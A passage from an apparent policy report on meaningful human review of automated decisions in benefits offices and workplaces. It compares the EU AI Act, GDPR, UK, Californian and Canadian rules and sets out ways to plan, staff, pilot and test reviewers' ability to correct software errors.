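The worker does not have to find the cause or persuade a senior manager. The line also stops by default unless someone deals with the problem, whereas Robodebt continued unless someone senior decided to end it. The four-hour limit in the housing office's rule copies Toyota's default.

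The comparison works less well for detecting errors, because a wrong refusal looks just like a right one, whereas a worker can often see or feel that a door does not fit. A single odd case may simply reflect an unusual applicant, so an office usually has to look for similar cases before it knows whether there is a fault. Stopping a benefits system can also do more harm than the lost production from a stopped assembly line, because it can leave people without money for food.

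The biggest difference is what the worker objects to. An assembly worker pulls the cord when a car does not match the agreed design, but Robodebt's averaging was the agreed design, and the software was largely carrying it out as intended. If an assembly worker believed the design itself was illegal, she could pull the cord, but her team leader would have no power to change the design.

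## What the law requires of employers and agencies

The law already requires organisations to give reviewers some of what they need, but how much depends on where the reviewer works and what the software decides. The EU's AI Act and Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making specify what organisations must provide to the people who oversee a system. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its UK counterpart and California's privacy rules work indirectly, by imposing extra duties when software makes a decision alone. An organisation avoids those duties if a person is really involved. Leaving reviewers untrained does not in itself break these rules, but an employer that does so may no longer be able to claim that a person made the decision.

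| Law | Whom it covers | Does it bind now? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI systems | No; from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | National authorities, which cannot yet act on these duties |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Any organisation that supplies AI systems or uses them at work | Yes, since February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 | National authorities |
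| GDPR, Article 22 | Almost any organisation that handles personal data | Yes, since May 2018 | Data protection authorities and courts |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same, in the UK | Yes, since February 2026 | The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and courts |
| California's privacy rules on automated decisions | Mostly larger businesses | In force since January 2026, but existing users have until January 2027 to comply | The state privacy agency and the attorney general |
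| California's SB 947 | Public and private employers | No; from 1 July 2027 | The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments and agencies | Yes | The government itself; the directive sets no fines |

### Delays and gaps in the AI Act

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as recruitment, consumer credit, public benefits and policing. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

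Many high-risk systems will be exempt for longer, because the duties apply to a system already in use on the starting date only once somebody significantly changes its design. A bank that introduces a credit model in November 2027 could keep using it for years without meeting the duties. The exemption may give the bank a reason to put off a redesign that would remove a recurring error. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for public authorities and their suppliers.

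The act also covers only AI. If the benefits office's housing software just compares last month's pay with a limit, it is probably outside the act, as Poland's profiling of job seekers and Australia's income averaging might have been. Rule-based software can still count as AI, because the Omnibus lists expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules that people have written, among the AI technologies it covers. The GDPR and Canada's directive apply whatever the technology.

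### Real and token human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts serious decisions based solely on automated processing, but allows them if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In most of these cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, an employer cannot avoid the article by having somebody merely click "confirm". The person reviewing the decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data.

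Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) quotes advice from the UK regulator, the ICO, that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding a system. The GDPR still applied in the UK at the time. The ICO also wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs.

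In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts after its software had flagged possible fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court regarded the staff's role as little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had. An employer that relies on human review should therefore expect to have to prove that the review was real.

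In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. This may be true even when a loan officer signs each refusal, if the score has in effect determined the outcome. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

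The UK replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The act relaxed the general restriction on such decisions, but strict limits remain for those that use sensitive information such as health data. An organisation must tell people about a significant automated decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

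The act's only guidance on what makes human involvement meaningful is that organisations must consider how far a decision relies on profiling. The regulator, the ICO, explains the term in its draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (31 March 2026). Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that, under the draft, businesses should thoroughly assess the level of human involvement and be cautious about letting software make final decisions rather than just analyse candidates' data.

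UK employers have a binding test to meet but no final guidance on how to meet it. The consultation on the ICO's draft guidance closed on 29 May, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, and the ICO planned to publish a final version in the summer. But Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still calls the guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming". The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. A&O Shearman's *ICO Launches Call For Evidence On Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the ICO was collecting evidence for the code until 20 November 2026. The code will probably not take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq.

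Many employers may not be meeting this requirement. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO concluded many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. Interviews with 30 employers cannot show how common the problem is across the country, but the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

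California's privacy regulator has written the most precise definition of human involvement. Its rules apply when software replaces or substantially replaces a person in making decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, must review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Someone who understands the output but can't change the decision doesn't count, nor does a senior manager who approves it without review.

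### Duties to train and inform reviewers

The AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing a high-risk system between its supplier (the "provider") and the organisation that uses it (the "deployer"). Article 14 mostly binds the supplier, which must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. The design must also let them disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system.

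The second paragraph of Article 26, as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Omnibus did not amend this sentence. The sentence comes closer than any of the other laws to listing what a reviewer needs, but it leaves the employer to work out how much of each is necessary. The article's third paragraph also preserves the employer's freedom to organise its own resources.

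The division helps the benefits clerk see who is responsible when she can't override a decision. The office can take up a missing override button with the supplier, but the office is at fault if the button exists and her manager forbids her to use it. Article 26 also covers faults that affect many cases. An organisation that has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use.

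Article 4 is much weaker, but it already applies, and it covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. It originally required organisations to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they need only "take measures to support" the development of AI literacy and do not have to guarantee any particular level. The European Union explains in the Omnibus that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones in particular.

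*AI literacy*, a page by the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the act's definition of AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A general course could easily satisfy this definition. From December 2027, however, Article 26 will require people who oversee a recruitment system to have the training necessary for that task, so a general course will not be enough for them.

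Before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace, an employer must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers that they "will be subject to" its use. This duty clearly covers staff whose performance the system scores. It is less clear whether it covers the benefits clerk, since the software assesses applicants and not her. Even where the duty applies, the employer has to say only that it will use the system, not how the system fails or how anyone's job will change.

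Canada's directive requires more training for systems that could do more harm. Before launching a system, a federal agency must assign it one of four impact levels. Training duties begin at the second level, with documentation on the system's design and operation. At the third, staff must also complete training courses. At the fourth, they must repeat the training, and the agency must have a way to verify that they completed it. At the two highest levels, a person must also make the final decision. These training rules are easier to apply than a requirement for "necessary training", but an agency that underestimates a system's impact will also provide too little training.

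### Discipline and dismissal in California

California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. The text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) forbids an employer from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews.

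The employer may not use the output for the decision if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer cannot corroborate it. But the law does not require the employer to train the reviewer, give her enough time or choose somebody independent of the manager who wants the dismissal.

Another weakness is that the law lets a reviewer use either the data that produced the output or other information, which seems to allow her to check the output against that data alone. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer because it recorded him as idle for two hours, when in fact his scanner was broken. The recommendation will match the scanner data, so the reviewer will discover the error only if she asks the packer or looks at the repair log.

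The employer must give the employee a separate written notice in plain language. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed and corroborated the output, and it must name someone to contact. The employee can ask for a description of the data about him that the system used. That description could reveal that the scanner was broken, but he would receive it only after losing his job.

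The law does not cover decisions on hiring, pay or shifts, and it does not define "primarily". Unions and employers can waive it in a collective agreement that protects workers from algorithmic management in another way. Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. CalMatters' record shows that the bill would have let workers sue their employers themselves, and an analysis by the California Legislature describes a ban on using customer ratings as the only or main input.

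The penalty is $500 per violation, which may be less than a careful investigation costs, but a prosecutor or the Labor Commissioner can also seek punitive damages in court. The burden of proof may matter more than the penalty. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. An employer will find that hard to prove without a record of what its reviewer checked.

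### The duties compared

| Law | Information | Training | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's capacities and limits | Whatever is necessary | Yes | Perhaps, as part of "necessary support" |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | General knowledge of AI | Measures to support AI literacy | No | No |
| GDPR, Article 22, with its guidelines | All data relevant to the case | Competence, however acquired | Yes | Only by implication |
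| UK GDPR | Left to guidance | Left to guidance | Left to guidance | Left to guidance |
| California's privacy rules | The output and other relevant information | Must know how to interpret the output | Yes | Only by implication |
| SB 947 | The data behind the output, or other evidence | No | The reviewer can block use of the output | No |
| Canada's directive | Documentation from the second level | Courses from the third level | A person decides at the two highest levels | No |

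### A trained reviewer who needs her manager's consent

Suppose an employer uses AI to reject job applicants, and a recruiter reviews the rejections. She has completed good training and can see every application, but she needs her manager's consent to put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist. The manager reads only the applications she sends him. None of the texts covers this arrangement directly, so what follows is one reading of them.

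The applications she disputes carry fairly little legal risk under the GDPR. The manager can change the result, and if he reads the file properly, a competent person has made the decision. The rejections she confirms are riskier because the only person who looked at them had no authority to change them. An applicant could argue that the software alone made the decision. The employer could reply that she could have stopped any rejection by sending it to someone with that authority. This reply is much stronger if the manager answers promptly and often agrees with her than if he turns down nearly every request.

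The UK test may well lead to the same argument, because it also depends on whether a person was really involved. California's privacy rules give the employer less room to argue, because they require the person who analyses the output to have the authority to change the decision. When a rejection is confirmed, the recruiter has analysed the output but lacks that authority, and the manager has the authority but hasn't done the analysis. The employer would probably have to treat those rejections as automated decisions.

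From December 2027, the AI Act will require employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary authority. An employer whose only overseer is the recruiter probably would not comply. It could name her and the manager as joint overseers, since the act does not say that one person must hold all the powers. But the manager, who makes the final decision, would then need the necessary competence and training too, so training only recruiters would not be enough.

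SB 947 does not cover recruitment, but it would change this arrangement if the recruiter were checking a proposed dismissal. If she were the reviewer and concluded that the output was misleading, the employer could not use it, even if her manager disagreed. The manager could still dismiss the employee on other grounds, or the employer could name him as the reviewer from the start.

In a Canadian federal agency, the rule on who decides depends on the system's impact level. At the lower levels, the software may decide without a person, so requiring an officer to get her manager's consent doesn't break the rule. At the higher levels, a person must make the final decision, and the agency should be able to say whether that person is the officer or her manager.

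The simplest way to satisfy all these texts is to let the recruiter restore an applicant herself and have the manager check a sample of those decisions afterwards. If the employer insists that the manager approve each restoration first, the manager should also read some of the rejections the recruiter has confirmed, and the employer should not send an applicant a rejection letter while a request to restore them is pending.

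### What the texts leave open

None of these laws sets a minimum time for each case. A duty to consider all the relevant data implies enough time to read it, and "necessary support" in the AI Act could reasonably include a manageable workload. But an employer that allows 40 seconds per file can argue that its cases are simple, and a regulator has no legal minimum to cite in response. The employer's own records would probably be the best evidence that reviewers have too little time. If opening the documents and comparing them with the output takes four minutes, a reviewer who closes 60 files in an hour cannot have done this for most of them.

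The texts also mostly cover whether a reviewer has formal authority to change a decision, and rarely what happens to her if she changes one. The ICO's 2019 advice is an exception. SB 947 bans retaliation against employees who assert their rights or help enforce the law, which might protect a reviewer who reports a violation. It is less clear that it protects a reviewer who only displeases her manager by finding an output misleading.

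The largest gap in these rules is that they do not require proof that oversight works in practice. Article 14 of the AI Act says that people must be able to oversee a system effectively, but the supplier has to show only that the design allows this, not that the staff of a particular office can do it. For systems at the highest level, Canada requires proof that staff completed their training, but this does not show that they can recognise an error. California requires a dismissal notice to say that a person corroborated the system's output, but not how long that person spent checking it.

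The European Commission could settle some of this in the guidelines that the Omnibus requires it to write on Article 26. It could define what counts as necessary training and support, and ask employers to record how many wrong outputs their reviewers catch. Until then, an employer can keep complete training records and give staff a written right to override the system without knowing whether they correct anything.

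## Planning the new jobs before the system starts

An office can find many of the gaps before launch, while the people who decide claims by hand still work there and the office can still ask the supplier for a missing field or button. The steps below assume that the benefits office has chosen the housing software but not switched it on. They draw on the failures in earlier sections and on some research into job design, but no trial supports the procedure as a whole. There is little research on how to divide the work. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on human-centred workplaces and found 14 on who has the authority to decide and four on how to divide tasks between people and AI.

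### Listing the work and the errors that staff catch now

The office should start by finding out what clerks do, which is usually more than their job description covers. Someone other than their manager can sit with several clerks for a few days and note each task, how long it takes and which documents they open. The observer should also ask what they corrected that week without being told to. One clerk might mention that she rings applicants whose rent looks too low for the area, because some of them enter a week's rent as a month's. No procedure requires the call and she doesn't record it, so a planner who worked from the written procedures would miss both the error and the check.

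A German logistics company took a similar approach before it used sensors and AI to analyse manual work in its warehouses. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling, 2024) reports that engineers asked workers about machine problems, waiting times and awkward workstations, and described every process in detail before deciding where to put the sensors. One engineer said they often spotted problems just by watching and talking to people.

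Appeals, complaints and reversed decisions add the errors that clerks did not catch.

Next to each task, the office then writes who or what will do it after the launch: the software, a clerk, another team, the applicant or nobody. The call about the rent would be marked "nobody" if the software accepted any figure in the rent field. Tasks marked "the applicant" also need a second look, because the applicant may be unable to do them. Under Robodebt, for example, recipients had no legal power to demand the payroll records they needed.

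### Giving each error to someone who can see it and act

For each foreseeable error, the office needs a person who will see the evidence and have the power to act on it. If one person sees the error and another has the power to respond, the office must decide how the case gets from the first to the second and how quickly. An entry such as "staff will monitor" is too vague, because each clerk may assume a colleague is doing it.

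This is a completed table for the housing software. The details are invented, and the real version would also give names and deputies.

| What could go wrong | Who can see it, and where | What that person does | Who acts if it keeps happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software treats overtime as normal pay | Reviewer: the income figure beside the payslips | Overrides the refusal | Income rules team looks for similar cases |
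| An applicant enters weekly rent as monthly rent | Reviewer: a warning that the rent is unusually low | Rings the applicant and corrects the figure | Supplier rewords the form |
| The software cannot read a document | Intake clerk: a daily list of unreadable files | Holds the decision and asks for a new copy | Supplier repairs the scanning |
| The software approves a claim that it should refuse | Reviewer: a random sample of approvals | Corrects the decision before the first payment | Income rules team checks other approvals |
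| The claim does not fit the form | Front-desk clerk: the applicant's own account | Sends it to the manual decisions team | Head of benefits takes that type of claim out of the software |
| The nightly update reverses an override | Income rules team: a morning list of changed overrides | Restores the override | Operations manager holds the letters |
| Refusals jump after an update | Income rules team: a daily count of refusals by reason | Checks a sample the same day | Operations manager holds the letters or stops the software |
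| An applicant rings to dispute a refusal | Call adviser: the reason, the income figure and the documents | Reopens the claim and sends it to a reviewer | Income rules team compares the disputes |
| A housing rule in the software may be unlawful | Any employee: the rule, or a case that it treats oddly | Reports it to a lawyer outside the team | Head of benefits suspends the rule |
| Reviews take longer than planned | Review supervisor: the queue at noon | Calls in trained clerks | Operations manager sends fewer claims to the software |

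Filling in the table can show that the office needs to order new features it had not thought of, in this case the rent warning and the morning list of changed overrides. If nobody will be able to see a certain error, the office can keep the affected type of claim out of the software, ask the supplier to make the error visible, or have a senior manager accept the risk in writing.

Each person named in the table should also try out her step on a test claim, using her own login, because a planner can easily assign a task to someone whose account doesn't allow it. Unforeseen errors will still occur, and staff should record them in the fault log.

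### A checking job that people can do well

The table could leave a reviewer doing nothing but comparing figures on a screen. Work design theory, a branch of organisational psychology, studies how people's tasks, relationships and responsibilities affect their motivation and performance. In one recent version, the SMART model, good work has five features.

- Stimulating: the job has some variety and uses different skills.
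- Mastery: the employee knows what her job is, how it fits into the wider process and how well she is doing it, which requires feedback.
- Autonomous: she has some control over when and how she works.
- Relational: she has contact with colleagues and can see how her work helps others.
- Tolerable: the workload is manageable and her duties do not conflict.

Faas and colleagues applied this model to human oversight in the workshops on AI grading mentioned in the first section. The 12 participants worked in groups of three, and each group met for two two-hour sessions. In the first session, they checked the grades, wrote down how they had approached the task, and discussed what would have helped. In the second, they designed a better screen on paper. The researchers looked for recurring themes in the recordings, compared the themes with the SMART model, and drew up 12 points for designers to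 consider.

The researchers had told participants to oversee the system, but most went back to grading. One blamed the layout of the answers for their return to "old habits of grading exams". Participants were unsure who was responsible for the grades, and some felt bored or useless. Others felt so responsible for errors that they would have been willing to finish the checking in their free time.

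The kind of error participants looked for also affected how they felt. One looked for points the AI should not have awarded, and felt bad about taking them away from students. Another looked for students who would fail because of an AI error, and had a more positive experience than the rest of the group. This is only one person's experience, but telling reviewers whom their checks protect takes an employer very little effort.

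Most of the participants' ideas for the screen are easy to transfer, such as sorting cases by the AI's confidence or putting borderline fails in a separate area, but two need more care. Some groups removed the button for accepting individual grades because it made them feel they had to check every answer. In a benefits office, removing it would make it impossible to tell a claim the reviewer had checked from one she had never opened, unless the software recorded this another way. One group also separated finding errors from fixing them, and some participants preferred to ask the AI to grade an answer again rather than change the grade themselves. This might stop a reviewer from redoing the software's work, but a tenant facing eviction would wait longer for the correction.

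Faas and colleagues offer their 12 points as topics for reflection, partly because the features can conflict. Contact with the people affected can make the work more meaningful but also harder to bear, and feedback on how many cases remain unchecked may overwhelm a reviewer who is not expected to check them all. The study did not measure how many grading errors people caught with the new designs, so it is better evidence of what makes checking unpleasant than of what makes it accurate.

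Some of these problems call for a change to the job, since no screen can add variety to six hours of payslips. The job description for the housing office might read as follows (the details are invented):

> **Housing claims reviewer.** You find and correct wrong decisions, so that people who qualify for housing support get it and public money does not go to people who do not. You review about 30 claims a day, in any order, which should take no more than six hours. Compare the income, rent and household on the screen with the documents. If they match, you do not need to recalculate the claim. You may change decisions on claims of up to £900 a month. Send larger claims, and any that do not fit the form, to the manual decisions team. Report every error, including those you correct. You also decide five claims a week without the software, and every fifth week you swap places with a colleague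 in the manual decisions team. On Fridays we tell you what happened to your changes and reports. If you do not have time to check a claim properly, leave it in the queue and tell your supervisor. This will not count against you. You are not responsible for claims that the software did not send you.

### Working out how many reviewers the office needs

All the figures in this example are invented. The housing software makes 600 decisions a day, and the office sends 20% of them, or 120, to a reviewer. A proper review takes 12 minutes on average, so the reviews take 24 hours of work a day. Each reviewer can spend about six hours a day on reviews, because she also has meetings, reports and unaided claims. The office therefore needs four reviewers.

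Suppose it has budgeted for two. They have 12 hours between them, which leaves six minutes for each claim. The office has these choices:

| Choice | Time per review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Employ four reviewers | 12 minutes | All 120 claims get a proper review |
| Keep two reviewers and change nothing else | 6 minutes | Reviewers skip some documents or some claims |
| Keep two reviewers and let the software decide only 300 claims | 12 minutes | All 60 selected claims get a proper review, but staff must decide the other 300 by hand |
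| Keep two reviewers and delay the letters | 12 minutes | The queue grows by 60 claims a day |

If deciding a claim by hand takes 25 minutes, 300 claims would occupy about 21 people, so automating fewer claims is an expensive way to avoid hiring two reviewers. Automating fewer makes more sense in the first months, when the office still has its experienced clerks and doesn't yet know how often the software is wrong.

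Letting claims wait works only during a temporary peak. After 20 working days at this rate, 1,200 claims would be waiting, and two reviewers would need another 20 days to clear them even if no new ones arrived. The office could instead review only 10% of decisions, which two people could do properly, but 60 more decisions a day would go out unchecked.

The office also has to allow for absences when it decides how many reviewers to employ. If each reviewer is absent one working day in five because of leave, illness or training, the office has to employ five to have four at work on average.

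The estimate of 12 minutes should come from timing real reviews, including the slow ones. If nine claims in ten take just under seven minutes and the tenth takes an hour, the average is about 12 minutes. An office that timed only typical claims would hire only slightly more than half the reviewers it needed.

Letting experienced staff go before the office knows how many reviewers it will need is risky. Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* reports a survey by the law firm Littler of nearly 500 executives, lawyers and personnel managers in Europe. Of these, 28% said their organisation had cut jobs because of "actual or anticipated" AI use, up from 13% in 2025. The 28% does not separate actual from anticipated use, but an employer that cuts jobs in anticipation has to guess how many reviewers to keep.

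### Involving staff in the plan

Clerks know about errors that managers have never seen, but they may not share this knowledge if they think the software will replace them or monitor their work.

The logistics company wanted to fit workers with wearable sensors for two weeks at a time, so that software could identify movements such as walking, lifting and bending. Krzywdzinski and colleagues interviewed managers, engineers and data scientists, and spent two days at one site observing how the system was introduced. Engineers told them that workers who distrusted the measurements, or had not heard about them beforehand, sometimes left the sensors off or deliberately worked more slowly, which would have made the data useless.

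German law requires employers to get the consent of the works council, the employees' elected representatives, for technology that could be used to monitor performance. The company and its central works council agreed to try the system at four sites if the local works councils also consented. After the pilot, they reached an agreement on its use. Workers could refuse to take part, and the company could use the data only anonymously. The company could not measure individual performance or record anything during breaks. The software could monitor workers in real time, but the agreement did not allow this.

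Negotiation gave workers real protection, and Krzywdzinski and colleagues credit it with steering management towards improving processes instead of pressuring individuals. It gave workers much less influence over how the company used the results. Engineers and local managers interpreted the data and proposed changes to layouts and machinery without involving the workers, who called themselves "lab rats". The reported terms of the agreement include no right to training or to challenge the engineers' conclusions.

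This is a single case, and the system measured work rather than deciding claims. But the case suggests that staff representatives should negotiate over more than monitoring and data protection. In the housing office, an agreement could also guarantee each reviewer training hours, a minimum time per review and the right to override the system, and give reviewers a place at the monthly meeting on errors. Reviewers should also help interpret the pilot's results, since they are most likely to know why a strange refusal happened.

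Surveys also suggest that participation works, but they cannot prove it. In early 2022, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 5,000 workers and 2,000 employers in manufacturing and finance in seven countries. In *The impact of AI on the workplace*, Lane, Williams and Broecke found that training and consultation were both associated with better outcomes for workers. Bahar (2025) cites the same data as showing that AI users who had received training were more likely to report positive outcomes.

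These are correlations. An employer that trains and consults its staff may also pay better, choose better software or have more reasonable managers, and any of these could explain the results. The OECD went further in a 2025 presentation, stating that outcomes "are better when they are consulted". The survey supports the existence of that pattern, but it does not show that outcomes will improve when an employer starts consulting. The outcomes were also workers' own reports about their jobs, which may have little to do with how many wrong decisions they correct. The OECD repeated the surveys in 2026 with more than 22,000 workers and 8,000 employers, but a larger survey of the same kind still cannot separate the effect of consultation from the effect of being a good employer.

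### Running the software beside the old process

In a pilot, the office runs the software on real claims while clerks still make the actual decisions. The pilot might cover 50 claims a day for 20 working days. In the first half of the pilot, clerks decide each claim as usual without seeing the software's result. Two experienced colleagues then examine every disagreement without knowing which answer came from the software, because the clerk will sometimes be wrong. They should also examine some claims on which the clerk and the software agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

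In the second half, reviewers work with the real screen. They check the software's decisions and override those they think are wrong, while the old process still determines what the applicant receives. This shows how long reviews take, whether the documents open and whether an override is still there the next morning.

A pilot of 1,000 claims will probably reveal a common fault but can miss a rare one. If an error affects one claim in 1,000, the pilot has a 37% chance of including no examples of it. A pilot can also miss seasonal errors. One run in May would include few Christmas bonuses, so the office should add some old claims from January.

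The office should write down its conditions for going live before the pilot starts, because a manager who has already announced a launch date will be tempted to find the results good enough. It might require all of the following:

- Everyone in the responsibility table, and every deputy, has carried out their step on a test claim.
- The office employs enough reviewers for the average review time measured in the pilot.
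- Every reviewer has completed the training plan.
- Someone has explained every disagreement that would have left an eligible person without support, and the supplier has corrected the cause or the office has excluded that type of claim.
- Staff have worked through the manual fallback for a full day.
- Reviewers have listed their objections in writing, and the head of benefits has answered each one.

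If the office does not meet a condition, it postpones the launch or starts with a smaller group of claims. The person who decides whether to launch should see the full results, including the bad ones. The head of the department behind Robodebt never received the brief on the scheme's pilot.

The first version of the plan will contain mistakes, so the office should review the responsibility table after a few months. In Espinal Maya's illustration of a well-run factory, the firm reviews the division of work between people and AI every quarter, which seems a reasonable interval for a benefits office too.

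### When review costs too much

A manager may object that the checking uses up the savings that justified the software. In a June 2026 European Central Bank survey of eurozone workers, AI users who reported no increase in output most often blamed the time they needed to check and correct results, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Respondents were describing their own use of AI, so the survey doesn't show how much a benefits office would lose to checking.

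The objection is fairly weak in the housing example. Making 600 decisions by hand, at 25 minutes each, takes 250 hours. The four reviewers together spend 24 hours on their checks, about 10% of that time. Cutting the number of reviewers to two would save another 5% of the old workload but halve the time available for each review.

The objection is stronger for decisions that were already quick. If a clerk used to renew a parking permit in three minutes, and the office now reviews a fifth of the software's renewals for 12 minutes each, the reviews take an average of 2.4 minutes per permit, so the software would save the office 36 seconds per permit.

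In such cases, an office may do better to let the software decide alone and spend its money on appeals. Instead of trying to check 120 claims in six minutes each, the two housing reviewers could use the same 12 hours to spend 40 minutes on each of 15 appeals and 12 minutes on each of ten randomly chosen decisions. Applicants who appealed would have a reviewer who had read their file. The office would also stop claiming that a person had checked the other decisions, and the reviewers would no longer be blamed for errors they had no time to find.

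But this works only if the people affected can tell that a decision is wrong, know how to appeal and can wait for the answer without serious harm. A driver whose parking permit is wrongly refused by the software will notice at once, and the council can let him keep parking until it decides his appeal. A rejected job applicant usually can't tell whether the software misread her application, and the job may be filled before anyone reviews it. Many people who received false Robodebt demands paid them or gave up. For serious decisions, the law may also rule out full automation or allow it only on certain conditions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.

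Housing support fails part of this test, since a family may lose its home while it waits. The office could still fully automate some of the work. For instance, the software could approve straightforward claims on its own, while reviewers check a random sample of them and spend the rest of their time on refusals. If the office cannot properly review the refusals even then, and an appeal would come too late to prevent the harm, it should leave those decisions with its clerks.

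## Testing whether staff can correct errors

A few months after the launch, the benefits office will have training certificates, a written policy allowing staff to override the system, and a reviewer's name on every file sent for review. It can have all of these and still send out most of the wrong refusals. A certificate shows that a clerk passed a test on one day, the policy sets out what she may do, and her name on a file may mean only that she clicked "confirm". The office also cannot assume that its improvements worked, since Sterz and colleagues observe that training and confidence scores do not seem to help reviewers consistently.

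*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether an organisation meets the AI Act's oversight requirements. An auditor can work through a checklist, with questions such as whether there is a stop button and whether the reviewer has heard of automation bias. Alternatively, researchers can watch reviewers at work and record whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. The checklist is cheap, but an organisation can pass it even if its reviewers catch no errors. Observing reviewers requires expertise and money, the results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test.

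The paper suggests adding a study where the checklist gives no clear answer, but a small, inexpensive test is worth running even when the paperwork is in order. An experienced clerk with a spreadsheet can plant 50 known errors and count how many her colleagues find, though comparing several kinds of explanation takes a trained researcher. The office should decide beforehand what result it would accept, because people can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight.

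### What an override rate can show

Managers often look at the override rate first because the software can count overrides automatically. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 decisions and override ten. The software made ten mistakes in the first office and 80 in the second, and reviewers corrected nine in each. Both offices have an override rate of 1%, but reviewers corrected 90% of the errors in the first and 11% in the second.

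A high override rate is just as hard to interpret as a low one. The software may be poor, the cases may be unusual, or reviewers may be changing any decision that looks odd.

EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. EDPS accepts that this may reflect trust in the tool but says it also raises doubts about the officers' independent judgement. Judging whether officers can correct errors would also require knowing how often the recommendations were wrong and how many of the wrong ones were among the 5% that officers rejected.

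Sudden changes in the override rate are more informative than its level. If overrides halve in the week after a manager complains about them, and nobody has fixed the software, the complaint is the likely cause.

### Following an error through four steps

The first section described a wrong refusal that a clerk could correct only if four things happened. Each has a probability, and multiplying them gives the share of errors that the office corrects:

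> Share corrected = P(a reviewer gets the case) × P(she notices the error, if she gets the case) × P(she overrides, if she notices) × P(the change takes effect, if she overrides)

In an invented example, the software makes 40 errors a day. On average, reviewers get 50% of these cases (20), notice 60% of the errors in them (12) and override 50% of the decisions they notice are wrong (6). Of those overrides, 90% take effect, which corrects 5.4 errors a day, or 13.5% of the total.

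The table shows what happens if the office improves one step and the others stay the same.

| Change | Share corrected | Errors corrected a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 5.4 |
| Every override takes effect | 15% | 6.0 |
| Noticing rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | 20% | 8.1 |
| Use of the override rises from 0.5 to 0.9 | 24% | 9.7 |
| A reviewer gets every case | 27% | 10.8 |

Reviewers fail to notice eight errors a day and leave another six uncorrected after noticing them. The office gains more from getting reviewers to use the override than from training them to notice more errors, because at present they would leave half of any extra errors they noticed. The first step to examine is the one reviewers are least likely to complete, even if more errors are missed or left uncorrected at another step.

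Sending every case to a reviewer has the largest effect in the table, but probably wouldn't in practice, because the same staff would have half as long for each case. If their chance of noticing an error fell to 0.3, the share corrected would return to 13.5%. Improving one step can also improve another, since a clerk whose overrides take effect has more reason to look for errors.

The office should estimate all four probabilities from the same kinds of error. If it multiplies the rate at which staff notice errors in easy practice cases by the rate at which they override the system in difficult real cases, the result will not describe how staff handle either kind of case.

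### Sensitivity and the threshold for intervening

The formula counts only wrong decisions. A clerk who overrode everything would score very well on it, while ruining hundreds of correct decisions.

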